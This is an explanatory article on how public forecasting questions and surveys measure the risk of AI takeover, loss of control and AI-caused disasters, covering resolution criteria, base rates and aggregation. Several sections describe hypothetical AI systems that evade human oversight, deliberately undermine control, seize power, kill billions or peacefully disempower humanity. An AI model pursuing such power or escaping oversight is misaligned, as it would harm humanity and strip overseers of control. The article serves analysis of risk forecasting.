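# Public forecasting questions on AI takeover and rogue AI incidents: what they measure and how to read their base rates

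## What is a public forecasting question, and what does its probability claim?

A public forecasting question is a written question about a future event that many people answer with a probability, under rules its author sets in advance. Forecasting websites carry such questions on elections, wars, epidemics and company finances. Others are about whether an AI system will escape its operators' control or cause a disaster of a stated size, or whether AI systems will kill or permanently dominate much of humanity. The percentage beside a question is one group's estimate, on one day, of the chance that events will meet the question's written criteria by its deadline, as judged by whoever resolves it. Readers often take the percentage as the risk of whatever the title describes, but the estimate is narrower than that.

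### The parts of a question

On Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users write. One example, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, concerns incidents in 2026 that cause more than $100 million in damages. Its probability was 25% on 9 May 2026, with 26 traders, up from 22% three weeks earlier, with 23 traders.

The event is that an AI system "loses control" and directly causes damage. Any one of three things counts as losing control: the system operates in ways its developers did not intend, it evades human oversight, or it behaves autonomously in harmful ways. A trading program that misfires because of a bug and costs a bank $150 million therefore arguably qualifies, although nobody would say that the program had escaped. Writers on AI safety usually mean something much stronger by loss of control: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it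 is extremely costly or impossible.

The threshold is $100 million in damages that someone can quantify and trace to the system's uncontrolled behaviour. The incident must happen in 2026 and be public by 31 December. If a company has such an accident in November and discloses it the following February, the answer is still no.

The resolution criteria, which come next, are the written rules for deciding whether a question ends as yes, no or void. Here they list the admissible evidence (incident databases, regulatory filings, court documents, financial disclosures, major news outlets) and some edge cases. The answer is no if the system worked as designed, however harmful the design, or if the damage came from misuse, meaning a person caused it by using the system as a tool. According to a note above the criteria, an AI wrote them.

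Finally, someone has to decide how the question resolves, and this page doesn't name that person. By default, it is the market's creator. *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, a post that introduced the site, defends this arrangement as a way to allow questions without an objective test, such as whether the author will enjoy moving to Miami. The company can re-resolve or void any market, according to CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review*.

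A looser question on the same site shows how much the wording and the judge matter. Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* stood at 89% in July 2025. Its creator promises to read "attempts" to cause harm liberally, so a chatbot that starts advising people against security updates would count. The creator may also rely on information heard privately. The 89% does not conflict with the 25%, because the two questions cover different events and have different judges.

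Two sites can resolve a question about the same event differently. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes markets on who would perform at a Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics at the show but had no microphone. Polymarket ruled that she had performed, while Kalshi read its own terms more conservatively. More than $47 million had been traded on Kalshi's market alone. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, reports that traders have coined a rude word for people who predict an event correctly but lose the bet on a technicality in the resolution criteria.

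### Where the numbers come from

Four kinds of source publish probabilities about AI risk, and a "25%" is a different sort of object in each.

Metaculus is a forecasting site without a market. Each participant enters a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, so nobody can enter one in a million even if they believe it. The site combines these forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and excludes bots by default. The choice between a median and a mean can change the published number a good deal. For forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20%, the simple median is 60% and the mean is 53%. On Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the median was 75% and the mean 64.1% when 135 forecasters had answered.

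Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, only administrators, not question authors, may resolve a question. They treat the resolution criteria somewhat like a contract and ignore the background section when they rule. They can declare a question void as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or as "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them.

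On the prediction markets Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket, the probability comes from the price of a Yes share, which pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain by buying at any price below 0.70, and such purchases push the price up until buyers and sellers balance. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Manifold uses mana, play money that traders cannot turn into cash, and argues that prestige and a sense of progress motivate its users well enough.

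A market price is only roughly a probability, as a Polymarket page on the stock-market listing of the AI company Anthropic makes visible. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion stood at 65.5% in autumn 2026. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, so a buyer of both would have paid $1.056 for a certain dollar. The displayed 65.5% is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. For a likely outcome the gap hardly matters. For valuations below $1.25 trillion, however, the page showed 1.5%, and the same arithmetic gives a span from 0.6% to 2.4%, a factor of four. Anyone who reads a small market probability to the decimal is reading noise. (Questions about human extinction have a worse problem, since no winner could collect.)

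The third kind of number is a survey median. LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and reports the middle answer in each group. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Nobody trades on these figures, and they don't change after the survey.

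The newest kind uses AI models instead of human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, publishes weekly forecasts from an ensemble of models, each of which searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

### Binary, date and conditional questions

The loss-of-control question is binary, meaning it resolves as yes or no. A date question has no single cutoff date, so forecasters spread their probability over possible dates, and the site displays the median of the combined distribution. On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus median for the announcement of the first general AI system was February 2033, from about 1,900 forecasters, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. That range of about twelve years is more informative than the median, and reporting only that "Metaculus predicts 2033" leaves it out.

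People most often misread conditional questions, which concern what happens if something else happens first. One question in the same list, from Metaculus' Ragnarök series, was whether an AI failure will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. It stood at 25% with 468 forecasters. That is the probability that AI is the cause, given that a catastrophe has occurred. The overall chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is that figure multiplied by the chance of any global catastrophe. A companion question, on whether an AI catastrophe will reduce the population by 95% or more if one occurs, stood at 30% with 329 forecasters. Multiplying 25% by 30% gives a 7.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that severe, still assuming that some global catastrophe happens. If the condition is never met, Metaculus annuls the conditional forecast and nobody gets a score.

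Surveys use conditional questions to separate forecasters' views of the danger from their views of how fast AI will progress. LEAP's respondents estimated the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe, which the survey defines as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of everyone alive when the period began. If AI remains a capable assistant through 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median estimates were 5% and 10%. The 10% applies only to that second scenario and should not be quoted as the experts' overall estimate.

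### What an outcome can show

When questions resolve, sites can measure who forecasts well. The Brier score is the average, over many questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because the gap is squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe.

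Not every scoring rule rewards honest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. If forecasters received points equal to the probability they gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer of 17% would average 0.72 points, but an answer of 5% would average 0.80. A "proper" scoring rule removes this reward for exaggeration. Metaculus uses one based on the logarithm of the probability, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. It has also published Brier scores, including 0.108 for its community prediction on the questions that resolved in 2021.

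A score of that kind describes a body of forecasts and gives almost no information about any single one. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred opened a Metaculus question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, on whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave it 1%, and administrators resolved it as no in January 2025. Someone who had said 10% would also have expected a no nine times out of ten, so the outcome favours the 1% forecast over the 10% forecast by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.90. A yes would have favoured the 10% forecast by ten to one, but it would not have refuted the 1% forecast, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. Telling the two forecasters apart with any confidence takes something like a hundred comparable questions, among which one forecaster expects a single yes and the other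 expects ten.

### Base rates and yearly rates

A forecast with no track record usually starts from a base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened per unit of time or use. Suppose a family wonders whether its boiler will break down this winter. It has failed in one of the last fifteen winters, which suggests about 7%. But the boiler is old, and three of the twelve equally old boilers on the street failed last winter, which suggests 25%. Both counts are correct, but the rates differ because they come from different reference classes, the sets of past cases used to calculate them. Which class fits this boiler better can't be determined by arithmetic.

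The loss-of-control question involves the same choice. According to its background section, documented AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024, but most incidents to date involved misuse, false output or poor design. All AI incidents are therefore a poor reference class for uncontrolled systems that do $100 million of damage.

Base rates come per year, while forecasts come with deadlines, so comparing them takes a conversion. Let p be the probability that the event happens within a given number of years, and suppose the danger stays the same throughout. The hazard rate is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of getting through the whole period without the event is e raised to the power −(rate × years). That chance must equal 1 − p, and solving for the rate gives

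rate = −ln(1 − p) / years

For a 50% chance within ten years, −ln(0.5) is 0.693, and dividing by ten gives 0.069, or about 6.9% a year. Simply dividing 50% by ten would give 5%, which is too low: ten successive years at 5% add up to only a 40% chance, because the event can happen for the first time only once. (Strictly, 6.9% is a continuous rate, and the chance within any one calendar year is 6.7%. For small numbers the difference vanishes.)

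Readers often mistake a probability that rises with later deadlines for a growing danger, and the conversion helps prevent this. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has six deadlines for the same event. It counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths also suffice. The middle column below gives the prices on 30 October 2025. The right-hand column gives the chance, calculated from those prices, that the event happens in that year if it has not happened before.

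| Deadline (end of year) | Probability on Manifold | Implied chance within that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8% | – |
| 2026 | 25% | 18% |
| 2027 | 45% | 27% |
| 2028 | 54% | 16% |
| 2029 | 62% | 17% |
| 2030 | 71% | 24% |

The middle column rises steeply and the right-hand one has no trend. A steady chance of about 21% a year from 2026 would produce nearly the same prices.

Different deadlines can also make the event with the lower annual probability look more likely. LEAP's forecast is 62% by 2050, while Manifold's is 25% for a loss-of-control incident in 2026. Spread over the 24 and a half years that remained, LEAP's 62% comes to about 3.9% a year. Manifold's question had less than eight months left to run, so its 25% implies a rate of 0.45 a year, or a 36% chance over a full twelve months. Much of that gap presumably reflects Manifold's lower damage threshold and loose definition.

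Assuming a constant hazard is convenient, but there is little reason to expect one for AI. LEAP's experts gave median forecasts for the rapid-progress world of 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These imply a yearly rate of roughly 0.2% until 2050 and about half that afterwards, so a single average over the whole period would understate the risk before 2050.

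## What would have to happen for a question about AI takeover to resolve yes?

Most of the questions that people cite as forecasts of AI takeover would resolve yes only if a large part of humanity died. LEAP's question on AI catastrophe requires more than a tenth of the population to die within five years. A Metaculus series starts with a similar threshold, followed by a threshold of 95%. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), the smallest disasters in AIRO's questions cost a thousand lives or £1 billion, and the largest kill a tenth of the world's population.

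AI takeover usually means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), a philosophical working paper, describes AI systems that seize power in a way that disempowers humans. A takeover could kill billions of people, and many who worry about it expect that it would, but it could also happen with few deaths. A war or an epidemic could kill billions without any takeover. To infer anything about takeover from a probability of mass death, a reader therefore needs a view on how often the two occur together.

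### The Ragnarök series

Metaculus' Ragnarök series covers several possible causes of a global catastrophe. For AI, it uses three questions to go from a catastrophe occurring to AI nearly wiping out humanity.

The chain starts with a question that doesn't mention AI. The Metaculus user Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked whether the population will shrink by that much in any period of five years, from whatever cause. This is stricter than it looks, because births offset deaths. The world has roughly 130 million births and a little over 60 million deaths a year. If births continued at that rate, about 1.2 billion people would have to die in five years, on top of those who would have died anyway, before the population was down by 10%. LEAP's wording concerns only people alive at the start, so births offset nothing. Read literally, it even includes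 the 300 million or so who die in any five years, and about half a billion additional deaths would be enough. (Births would presumably drop in a disaster of this size, which would narrow the difference.)

The conditional question about cause in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, described earlier, resolves yes only if the catastrophe results principally from the deployment of one or more AI systems.

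The severity question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) sets the threshold at a 95% fall in population. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a 2022 forum post by the series' creator, the population must fall by at least 10% within five years and by at least 95% within 25 years. A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive, so the post calls it "(near) extinction".

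In early 2025 the community predictions were 33% for a catastrophe from any cause and 40% for AI as the cause. Multiplied, they give the chance of an AI catastrophe:

0.33 × 0.40 = 0.132, or about 13%

The 95% question stood at 50% at the time, so the chance of near-extinction through AI came to 6.6%.

Newer values give lower results. The 10% question was at 35% in November 2025, and the other two were at 25% and 30% on Metaculus in June 2026. The chain now gives about 9% (0.35 × 0.25) for an AI catastrophe this century and 2.6% (0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30) for near-extinction.

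Most of the movement came from the two AI questions. The forecast on the 95% question was especially unstable, going from 65% in October 2024 to 45% in March 2025, 22% in August 2025 and 30% in June 2026. With the other two questions at their latest values, the chance of near-extinction is 5.7% using the highest of these figures and 1.9% using the lowest. The number of forecasters on the 95% question rose from 241 to 329 between March 2025 and June 2026, so some of the change may reflect who was answering rather than new information about AI.

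### What the multiplication leaves out

The formula is correct for one person's beliefs, but applying it to the medians of three crowds can produce an estimate that nobody in any of the crowds holds.

Suppose Anna gives a 60% chance of a global catastrophe and an 80% chance that AI is the cause if one happens, Ben gives 30% and 20%, and Carla gives 10% and 50%. The medians are 30% and 50%, and their product is 15%. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives 48%, 6% and 5% for an AI catastrophe, with a median of 6%. The product of the medians is too high here because Anna gives high answers to both questions, probably because she expects AI to cause a catastrophe. With other answers, it can be too low. We would need the individual forecasts to tell whether it is too high or too low for the Ragnarök series, and many people answered only one of the questions.

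The medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. In early 2025 the middle half of forecasters ranged from 14% to 52% on whether a catastrophe of any kind would occur, and from 15% to 75% on whether AI would be the cause if one did. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying the high ends gives 39%.

The probability also depends on how forecasts are combined. In September 2023, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gave 6.16% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3.39% for near-extinction through AI, using a formula that gives more weight to forecasters with good records on resolved questions. In the comments, someone from Metaculus confirmed that for the 10% question this weighted forecast was lower than the ordinary community prediction. He also warned that each question has different forecasters, so the answers need not add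 up. Another commenter pointed out that the century could contain more than one catastrophe, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered epidemic in 2060. The chances of the separate causes can therefore add up to more than the chance of at least one catastrophe.

The weighted figures for nuclear war were 2.86% for a catastrophe and 0.06% for near-extinction, so forecasters expected only about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty to go that far. They expected more than half of AI catastrophes to do so, plausibly because many of them were imagining a hostile system that keeps killing after the first billion deaths, which is much closer to a takeover than to an accident. But the criteria don't require such a system, and the later drop in forecasts on the 95% question suggests that this view has become less common.

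### Fewer than 5,000 people

A newer Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), replaces the chain with a single step. Its threshold is so low that extinction would probably follow. The median published estimate of the smallest population a species needs to survive in the wild is 4,169.

Under the question's "but for" test, the collapse counts if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the substantial involvement of AI in the year before. The AI system does not have to malfunction or have goals of its own. If a sect used a chatbot to design a virus, released it within months and caused the collapse, the question would resolve yes, provided the sect could not have done it without the chatbot.

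In October 2025 the community prediction was 2%, from 76 forecasters. This figure is a median, which can hide wide disagreement. In January 2025, Metaculus displayed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1% for the same question, with 44 forecasters. If all forecasters counted equally, the more worried half must have averaged about 37%, so the 1% median described only the other half of a sharply divided group.

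| Metaculus question | What has to happen | Horizon | Value | Date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by 10% | A net fall of at least 10% within five years, from any cause | 2100 | 35% | November 2025 | 413 |
| AI as the cause | Given such a fall, it results principally from the deployment of AI systems | 2100 | 25% | June 2026 | 468 |
| Population falls by 95% | Given an AI catastrophe, the fall reaches at least 95% | 2100 | 30% | June 2026 | 329 |
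| Population below 5,000 | A fall to under 5,000 people that would not have happened "but for" AI | 2100 | 2% | October 2025 | 76 |

These values are hard to reconcile. The chain gives 2.6% for AI leaving fewer than about 400 million people, and the newer question gives 2% for AI leaving fewer than 5,000. Together, these imply that about three in four AI disasters that reached the first threshold would also reach the second. Yet 44 Metaculus forecasters gave only a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million for any reason. jzima (2017) asked whether humans would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and that forecast stood at 1% in November 2025, half the figure for AI reducing humanity to under 5,000. The more likely explanation is that different people answered the questions, although it is also possible to reconcile the numbers, since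 survivors might recover and the questions cover different causes.

### What a death count gets wrong

The case for counting deaths is that somebody can check the result. Harford recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed experts often make predictions too vague to hold them to, so he tied each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. A population figure is such a measure, but "humanity has lost control of its future" can't serve as one until someone specifies how to tell whether it has happened.

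The drawback is that a death count includes events that are not takeovers. Suppose two nuclear powers let AI systems choose targets, and in a border war the systems do exactly what the generals ordered. A billion and a half people die, but human governments stay in power. A judge could still find that the catastrophe resulted principally from the deployment of AI, particularly if the speed of the automated systems turned a skirmish into a world war. Whoever tagged the Ragnarök question on AI as the cause had something like this in mind, because the tags on Tamay's page include "Lethal autonomous weapon". The "but for" test would also count cases such as a war that begins because an AI early-warning system mistook a satellite launch for an attack.

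Forecasters read such questions broadly. In the written rationales that the Forecasting Research Institute collected for LEAP in 2026, forecasters who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Someone who thinks this way may give a high probability to AI-related catastrophe and a low one to takeover.

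A death count also misses any takeover that leaves people alive. Without any attack, companies, ministries and armies could hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and better at the job, until people no longer have the skills or leverage to take those decisions back. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and every question in the table would resolve no if it left people alive.

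### A question without deaths

Few forecasting questions concern power directly. One comes from a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute looked for events before 2030 that experts would find most informative about catastrophic AI risk. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* reproduces it with slight edits. It resolves yes if AI systems do any one of the following in a single country:

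- keep at least 1% of the population from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets for a year, or keep domestic entities from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens of a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months, for instance by revoking passports or driving licences
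- restrict access to the internet, or to lawful parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year

These criteria are concrete and come with figures for scale: about 2.5% of the US voting-age population cannot vote because of a felony conviction, and several Chinese banks froze more than $5 billion for at least nine months in 2022. But none of the five events requires anyone to have lost control of an AI system. If a government bought software to clean up its electoral roll and the software wrongly removed 6% of voters, the question would arguably resolve yes, even if a court restored them all a month after the election. A commenter on Manifold objected that most people would understand "administrative disempowerment" as something closer to AI taking over a national government through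 manipulation, blackmail, wealth or force.

These forecasts are weak evidence because few people made them. Manifold's market stood at 34% in December 2025 with five traders. Metaculus' version, which has the same title, stood at 7.9% in January 2025 with 16 forecasters, half of whom gave estimates between 3% and 23%.

A question can also leave the decision to later judges. The Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* concerns the probability that people in 2023 should have given to an AI disaster, meaning extinction or "a fate worse than extinction" before 2075. Its creator promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences in 2100. In September 2025 the market stood at 38%, with 17 traders. That figure is a guess at the probability future experts will endorse in hindsight, so it should not be quoted as a 38% chance of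 disaster. The wording allows for disasters without deaths, but the people polled would have to decide what counts as one.

### The dispute over "existential catastrophe"

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into the same problem in its adversarial collaboration, a study in which people worried about AI and sceptics tried to find out why they disagreed. The researchers wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia and, more generally, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviews with experts and several rounds of drafting, they still had no satisfactory resolution criteria for a dystopia, and they found "long-term potential" even harder to define. A judge would have to know what humanity could otherwise have become, and that it will never recover.

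They settled for extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", which means that either world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million, for a period of at least a million years that begins before 2100. No forecasting site could resolve a question over that period, so such criteria can only define what survey respondents should imagine. Some of the study's worried advisers approved the wording because they thought extinction and collapse covered enough of what concerned them.

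One reader of the study estimated that the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. By that estimate, someone who believes there is a 40% chance of such a takeover would have to answer 10%, and their view might look moderate. His main reason was that a takeover would probably make the economy grow. The AI systems, or whoever controlled them, would be building at enormous speed, so he thought GDP was very unlikely to collapse. He also expected the new rulers to keep some humans alive.

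He supported this with scenarios that fail both tests. In the bloodiest, AI systems kill billions while seizing the world, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, which is enough to support a very large population. In another, they kill almost everyone but freeze some people and revive humanity later. Other scenarios involve no massacre. In one, AI systems that control an AI company ally themselves with a powerful country, gain influence through trade and diplomacy, and never reach a point where killing people would help them. In another, governments grant legal rights to AI systems, which peacefully outcompete humans until the systems own nearly everything.

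He conceded that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful versions are, since everyone alive could lead a full and comfortable life. He also noticed that the study's worried participants seemed not to share his expectations, because their median forecast for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%. This is a serious point in the researchers' favour, because if the people most afraid of AI mostly fear mass death, a definition based on population captures most of what they mean. But it misses much of what people who expect a quieter takeover have in mind, and the published number doesn't show how many of them answered.

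As an alternative, he suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The researchers liked the focus on control of resources and power. Because people might deliberately choose AI successors and be right to do so, he added the condition that either nobody intended these systems to take over, or the people who did would later wish they had kept control or chosen better-aligned systems. He regretted that the criteria had to be so complicated. A judge would also have to establish what a system could do, which is much harder than counting deaths.

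### One case, several verdicts

The strong sense of loss of control introduced earlier, in which control is extremely costly or impossible to regain, matches the definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026. That definition covers only general-purpose AI systems. It doesn't mention deaths or damage, and it applies however people lost control. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts it in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* and uses the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" to decide what can be done. Scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly call for an emergency plan, while those in which it would be impossible can only be prevented. He divides the extremely costly scenarios into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, which include gradual disempowerment. He also notes that the field has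 not agreed on a definition and that other frameworks use broader ones.

The disasters that Harford describes in AIRO are losses of life or money, which someone can add up after the event. The loss-of-control definition instead describes a relationship between people and machines, so adding up losses would not show whether it had been met.

Suppose that by 2060, AI systems run every major institution, including governments, central banks, courts, armies and large companies. Nobody has died as a result, and most people are richer than their parents. But people can no longer change the arrangement. Elections have no effect, and every attempt to put humans back in charge has failed.

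| Definition or question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ragnarök series | No | The population has not fallen |
| Population below 5,000 | No | Same reason |
| LEAP's AI catastrophe | No | Fewer than 10% have died |
| AIRO's questions on lives and money | No | There are no deaths and no obvious loss to add up |
| Existential catastrophe in the adversarial collaboration | No | GDP and population are both high |
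| Administrative disempowerment | Probably no | People can still vote, travel and use their money, and the deadline was 2030 |
| Takeover in Bales' sense | Unclear | Humans are disempowered, but the systems may not have seized power |
| Control over whether humans live or die | Probably yes | The systems run the armies, but people may have chosen them as successors |
| Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report | Yes | Nobody controls the systems, and regaining control is impossible |

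The word "seized" is hard to apply if parliaments and boards of directors handed over their powers voluntarily, one office at a time, and people only later wanted them back. No AI system would have taken anything against human wishes at the time. Whether to call that a takeover is partly a matter of taste, but a resolver would have to choose. The administrative question is worse, because it would resolve no in a world where humans have permanently lost all political power, yet resolve yes over the botched electoral roll.

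Even the clear yes requires someone to establish that humans cannot regain control. Failed attempts are evidence of that, but the next one might succeed, so a cautious judge could wait indefinitely. The definition also would not strictly apply if thousands of narrow programs, rather than general-purpose systems, ran the institutions between them. Surveys can avoid such problems by asking only for an opinion. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks AI researchers about a combined outcome, "extinction or permanent disempowerment", as Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* notes. The imagined world would count as that outcome. But a respondent who expects everyone to die and one who expects everyone to live comfortably under AI rule can give the same answer, and the published median doesn't distinguish between them.

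## When does a disaster count as caused by AI?

Harm-threshold questions resolve yes once AI has caused a stated number of deaths or amount of damage, so resolvers don't have to judge who controls humanity's future. They only have to check that the disaster was large enough and that AI was responsible for it. Size is usually easy to check, since authorities count the dead and insurers add up the losses. Responsibility is harder, and question writers handle it so differently that the same accident can resolve yes on one site and no on another.

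### Deaths and dollars

Most thresholds pair a number of deaths with a sum of money, and reaching either one is enough. Metaculus' question about AI malfunctions before 2032 and Manifold's market with six deadlines both use 100 deaths or $1 billion. Metaculus also has a version of its question with higher thresholds, 1,000 deaths and $200 billion.

Lawmakers use similar figures. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a study of AI-enabled terrorism that he co-wrote at Harvard's Belfer Center. It covers attacks that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Casper says certain laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) use some of the same thresholds. California's SB 53, from 2025, is one such law.

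AIRO's thresholds are much higher. One is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated the severity of AI risks, starts its top level of harm at a million deaths or $100 billion. In Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, traders bet on how large an AI disaster will occur by 2027, and a thousand deaths count the same as a billion dollars.

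Dividing the money by the deaths shows how many dollars each author treats as equivalent to one death.

| Source of the threshold | Deaths | Damage | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, top level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Manifold, disaster by 2027 | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| AIRO, one of its levels | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
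| Metaculus, smaller question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Manifold, six deadlines | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Frontier AI laws | 50, or as many serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus, larger question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| LEAP's harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The last column varies by a factor of 20,000. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation uses about $13 million per life when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. By that standard, the deaths and the dollar losses are roughly equal harms only where the thresholds work out to $10 million or $20 million per death.

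A disaster reaches the money threshold first if its damage divided by its deaths is higher than the figure in the last column. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan killed nearly 20,000 people and cost an estimated $235 billion, or about $12 million per death. An AI disaster on that scale would pass AIRO's money threshold with a fifth of the deaths that AIRO requires. The expert study's money threshold is even lower. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, enough for the study's top level, although its death toll was hundreds of times below that level's death threshold.

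LEAP's forecast, by contrast, is mostly about whether AI will kill 50 people at once. Its $100 billion damage threshold hardly matters, because very few accidents do that much damage without killing 50 people. Failures that cost a great deal but kill nobody, as is true of most software failures, can easily resolve the Metaculus and Manifold questions but will almost never resolve LEAP's.

The two questions also differ on disasters that are below both of Metaculus' thresholds. Suppose an AI system mismanages a chemical plant, and the explosion kills 60 people and does $600 million of damage. Metaculus' question would stay open, because neither figure reaches its threshold. Manifold's market values each death at $10 million and adds the damage, for a total of $1.2 billion, so the explosion would count.

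### One accident or many

The questions differ in whether they add up harm from separate incidents and over what period. Manifold's market with six deadlines counts only damage from a single event. The market on disasters by 2027 counts harm over three days. In Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*, the deaths can come from different AI systems if they occur within 365 days. AIRO forecasts cumulative harm from AI-related incidents.

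Whether a market adds up deaths across incidents matters most for technologies that kill a few people at a time. Another Manifold market is about whether people will blame AI for at least 1,000 deaths before 2036. Its creator has ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars add up over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If self-driving cars replaced human drivers entirely and prevented 90% of those deaths, they would still kill about 4,000 people a year. The market could then resolve yes within three months, provided investigators attributed the deaths to the cars' AI. The single-event market might never resolve yes because of these cars, since no single crash kills 100 people.

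### Which causes count

The loosest test in use counts a disaster as caused by AI if it would not have happened "but for" the AI. Manifold's market with six deadlines applies this test, but only to "sufficiently advanced" AI models, which excludes ordinary software bugs and narrow programs such as speech recognition. If AI-led weapons carry out a strike that their operators did not intend, the resolver has to consider whether soldiers directing the strike by hand would have made the same mistake.

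The test applies to each accident separately, so AI can count as the cause of a disaster even if it saves lives overall. If AI pilots crashed half as often as human pilots, a human would still have avoided some of the AI's crashes, and one such crash of a large airliner would be enough to resolve the question yes.

The test also counts remote causes, such as an AI early-warning system whose false alarm leads a general to order an attack. A lawyer would then look for the proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it, and might well choose the general's order. The Forecasting Research Institute uses "proximate cause" in AIRO's question on AI catastrophes. That wording should exclude at least some disasters in which people made the fatal decisions.

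Other questions require AI to be the main cause. The criteria for Manifold's market on disasters by 2027 explain "primary cause" in terms of legal or moral fault. Courts currently find people and companies at fault, not software, so a resolver who applied the legal part literally could never answer yes.

Metaculus' two questions count a disaster only if an AI system malfunctions by behaving unexpectedly. They exclude disasters that someone ordered the system to cause and those that result from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system properly. The market on a million deaths similarly excludes incidents whose operators knew the risks and ignored them.

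These rules could exclude most real accidents, because investigators of industrial disasters nearly always find that somebody skipped a check or overruled a warning. On Manifold's market with six deadlines, the same finding would not prevent a yes. When a trader asked about a disaster in which people had not made the checks on an AI system that their contract required, the market's creator called it a clear yes.

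The question's creator finds misuse harder to judge. A disaster would not count if terrorists used ChatGPT to build a bomb that they could have built from a manual, but it would count if ChatGPT invented a new type of bomb that made a much bigger explosion. It would also count if someone told an AI system to cause a disaster and left the planning to it. The laws are broader. Under California's definition, it is enough for a model to contribute materially to the harm, for instance by giving expert help with a biological weapon.

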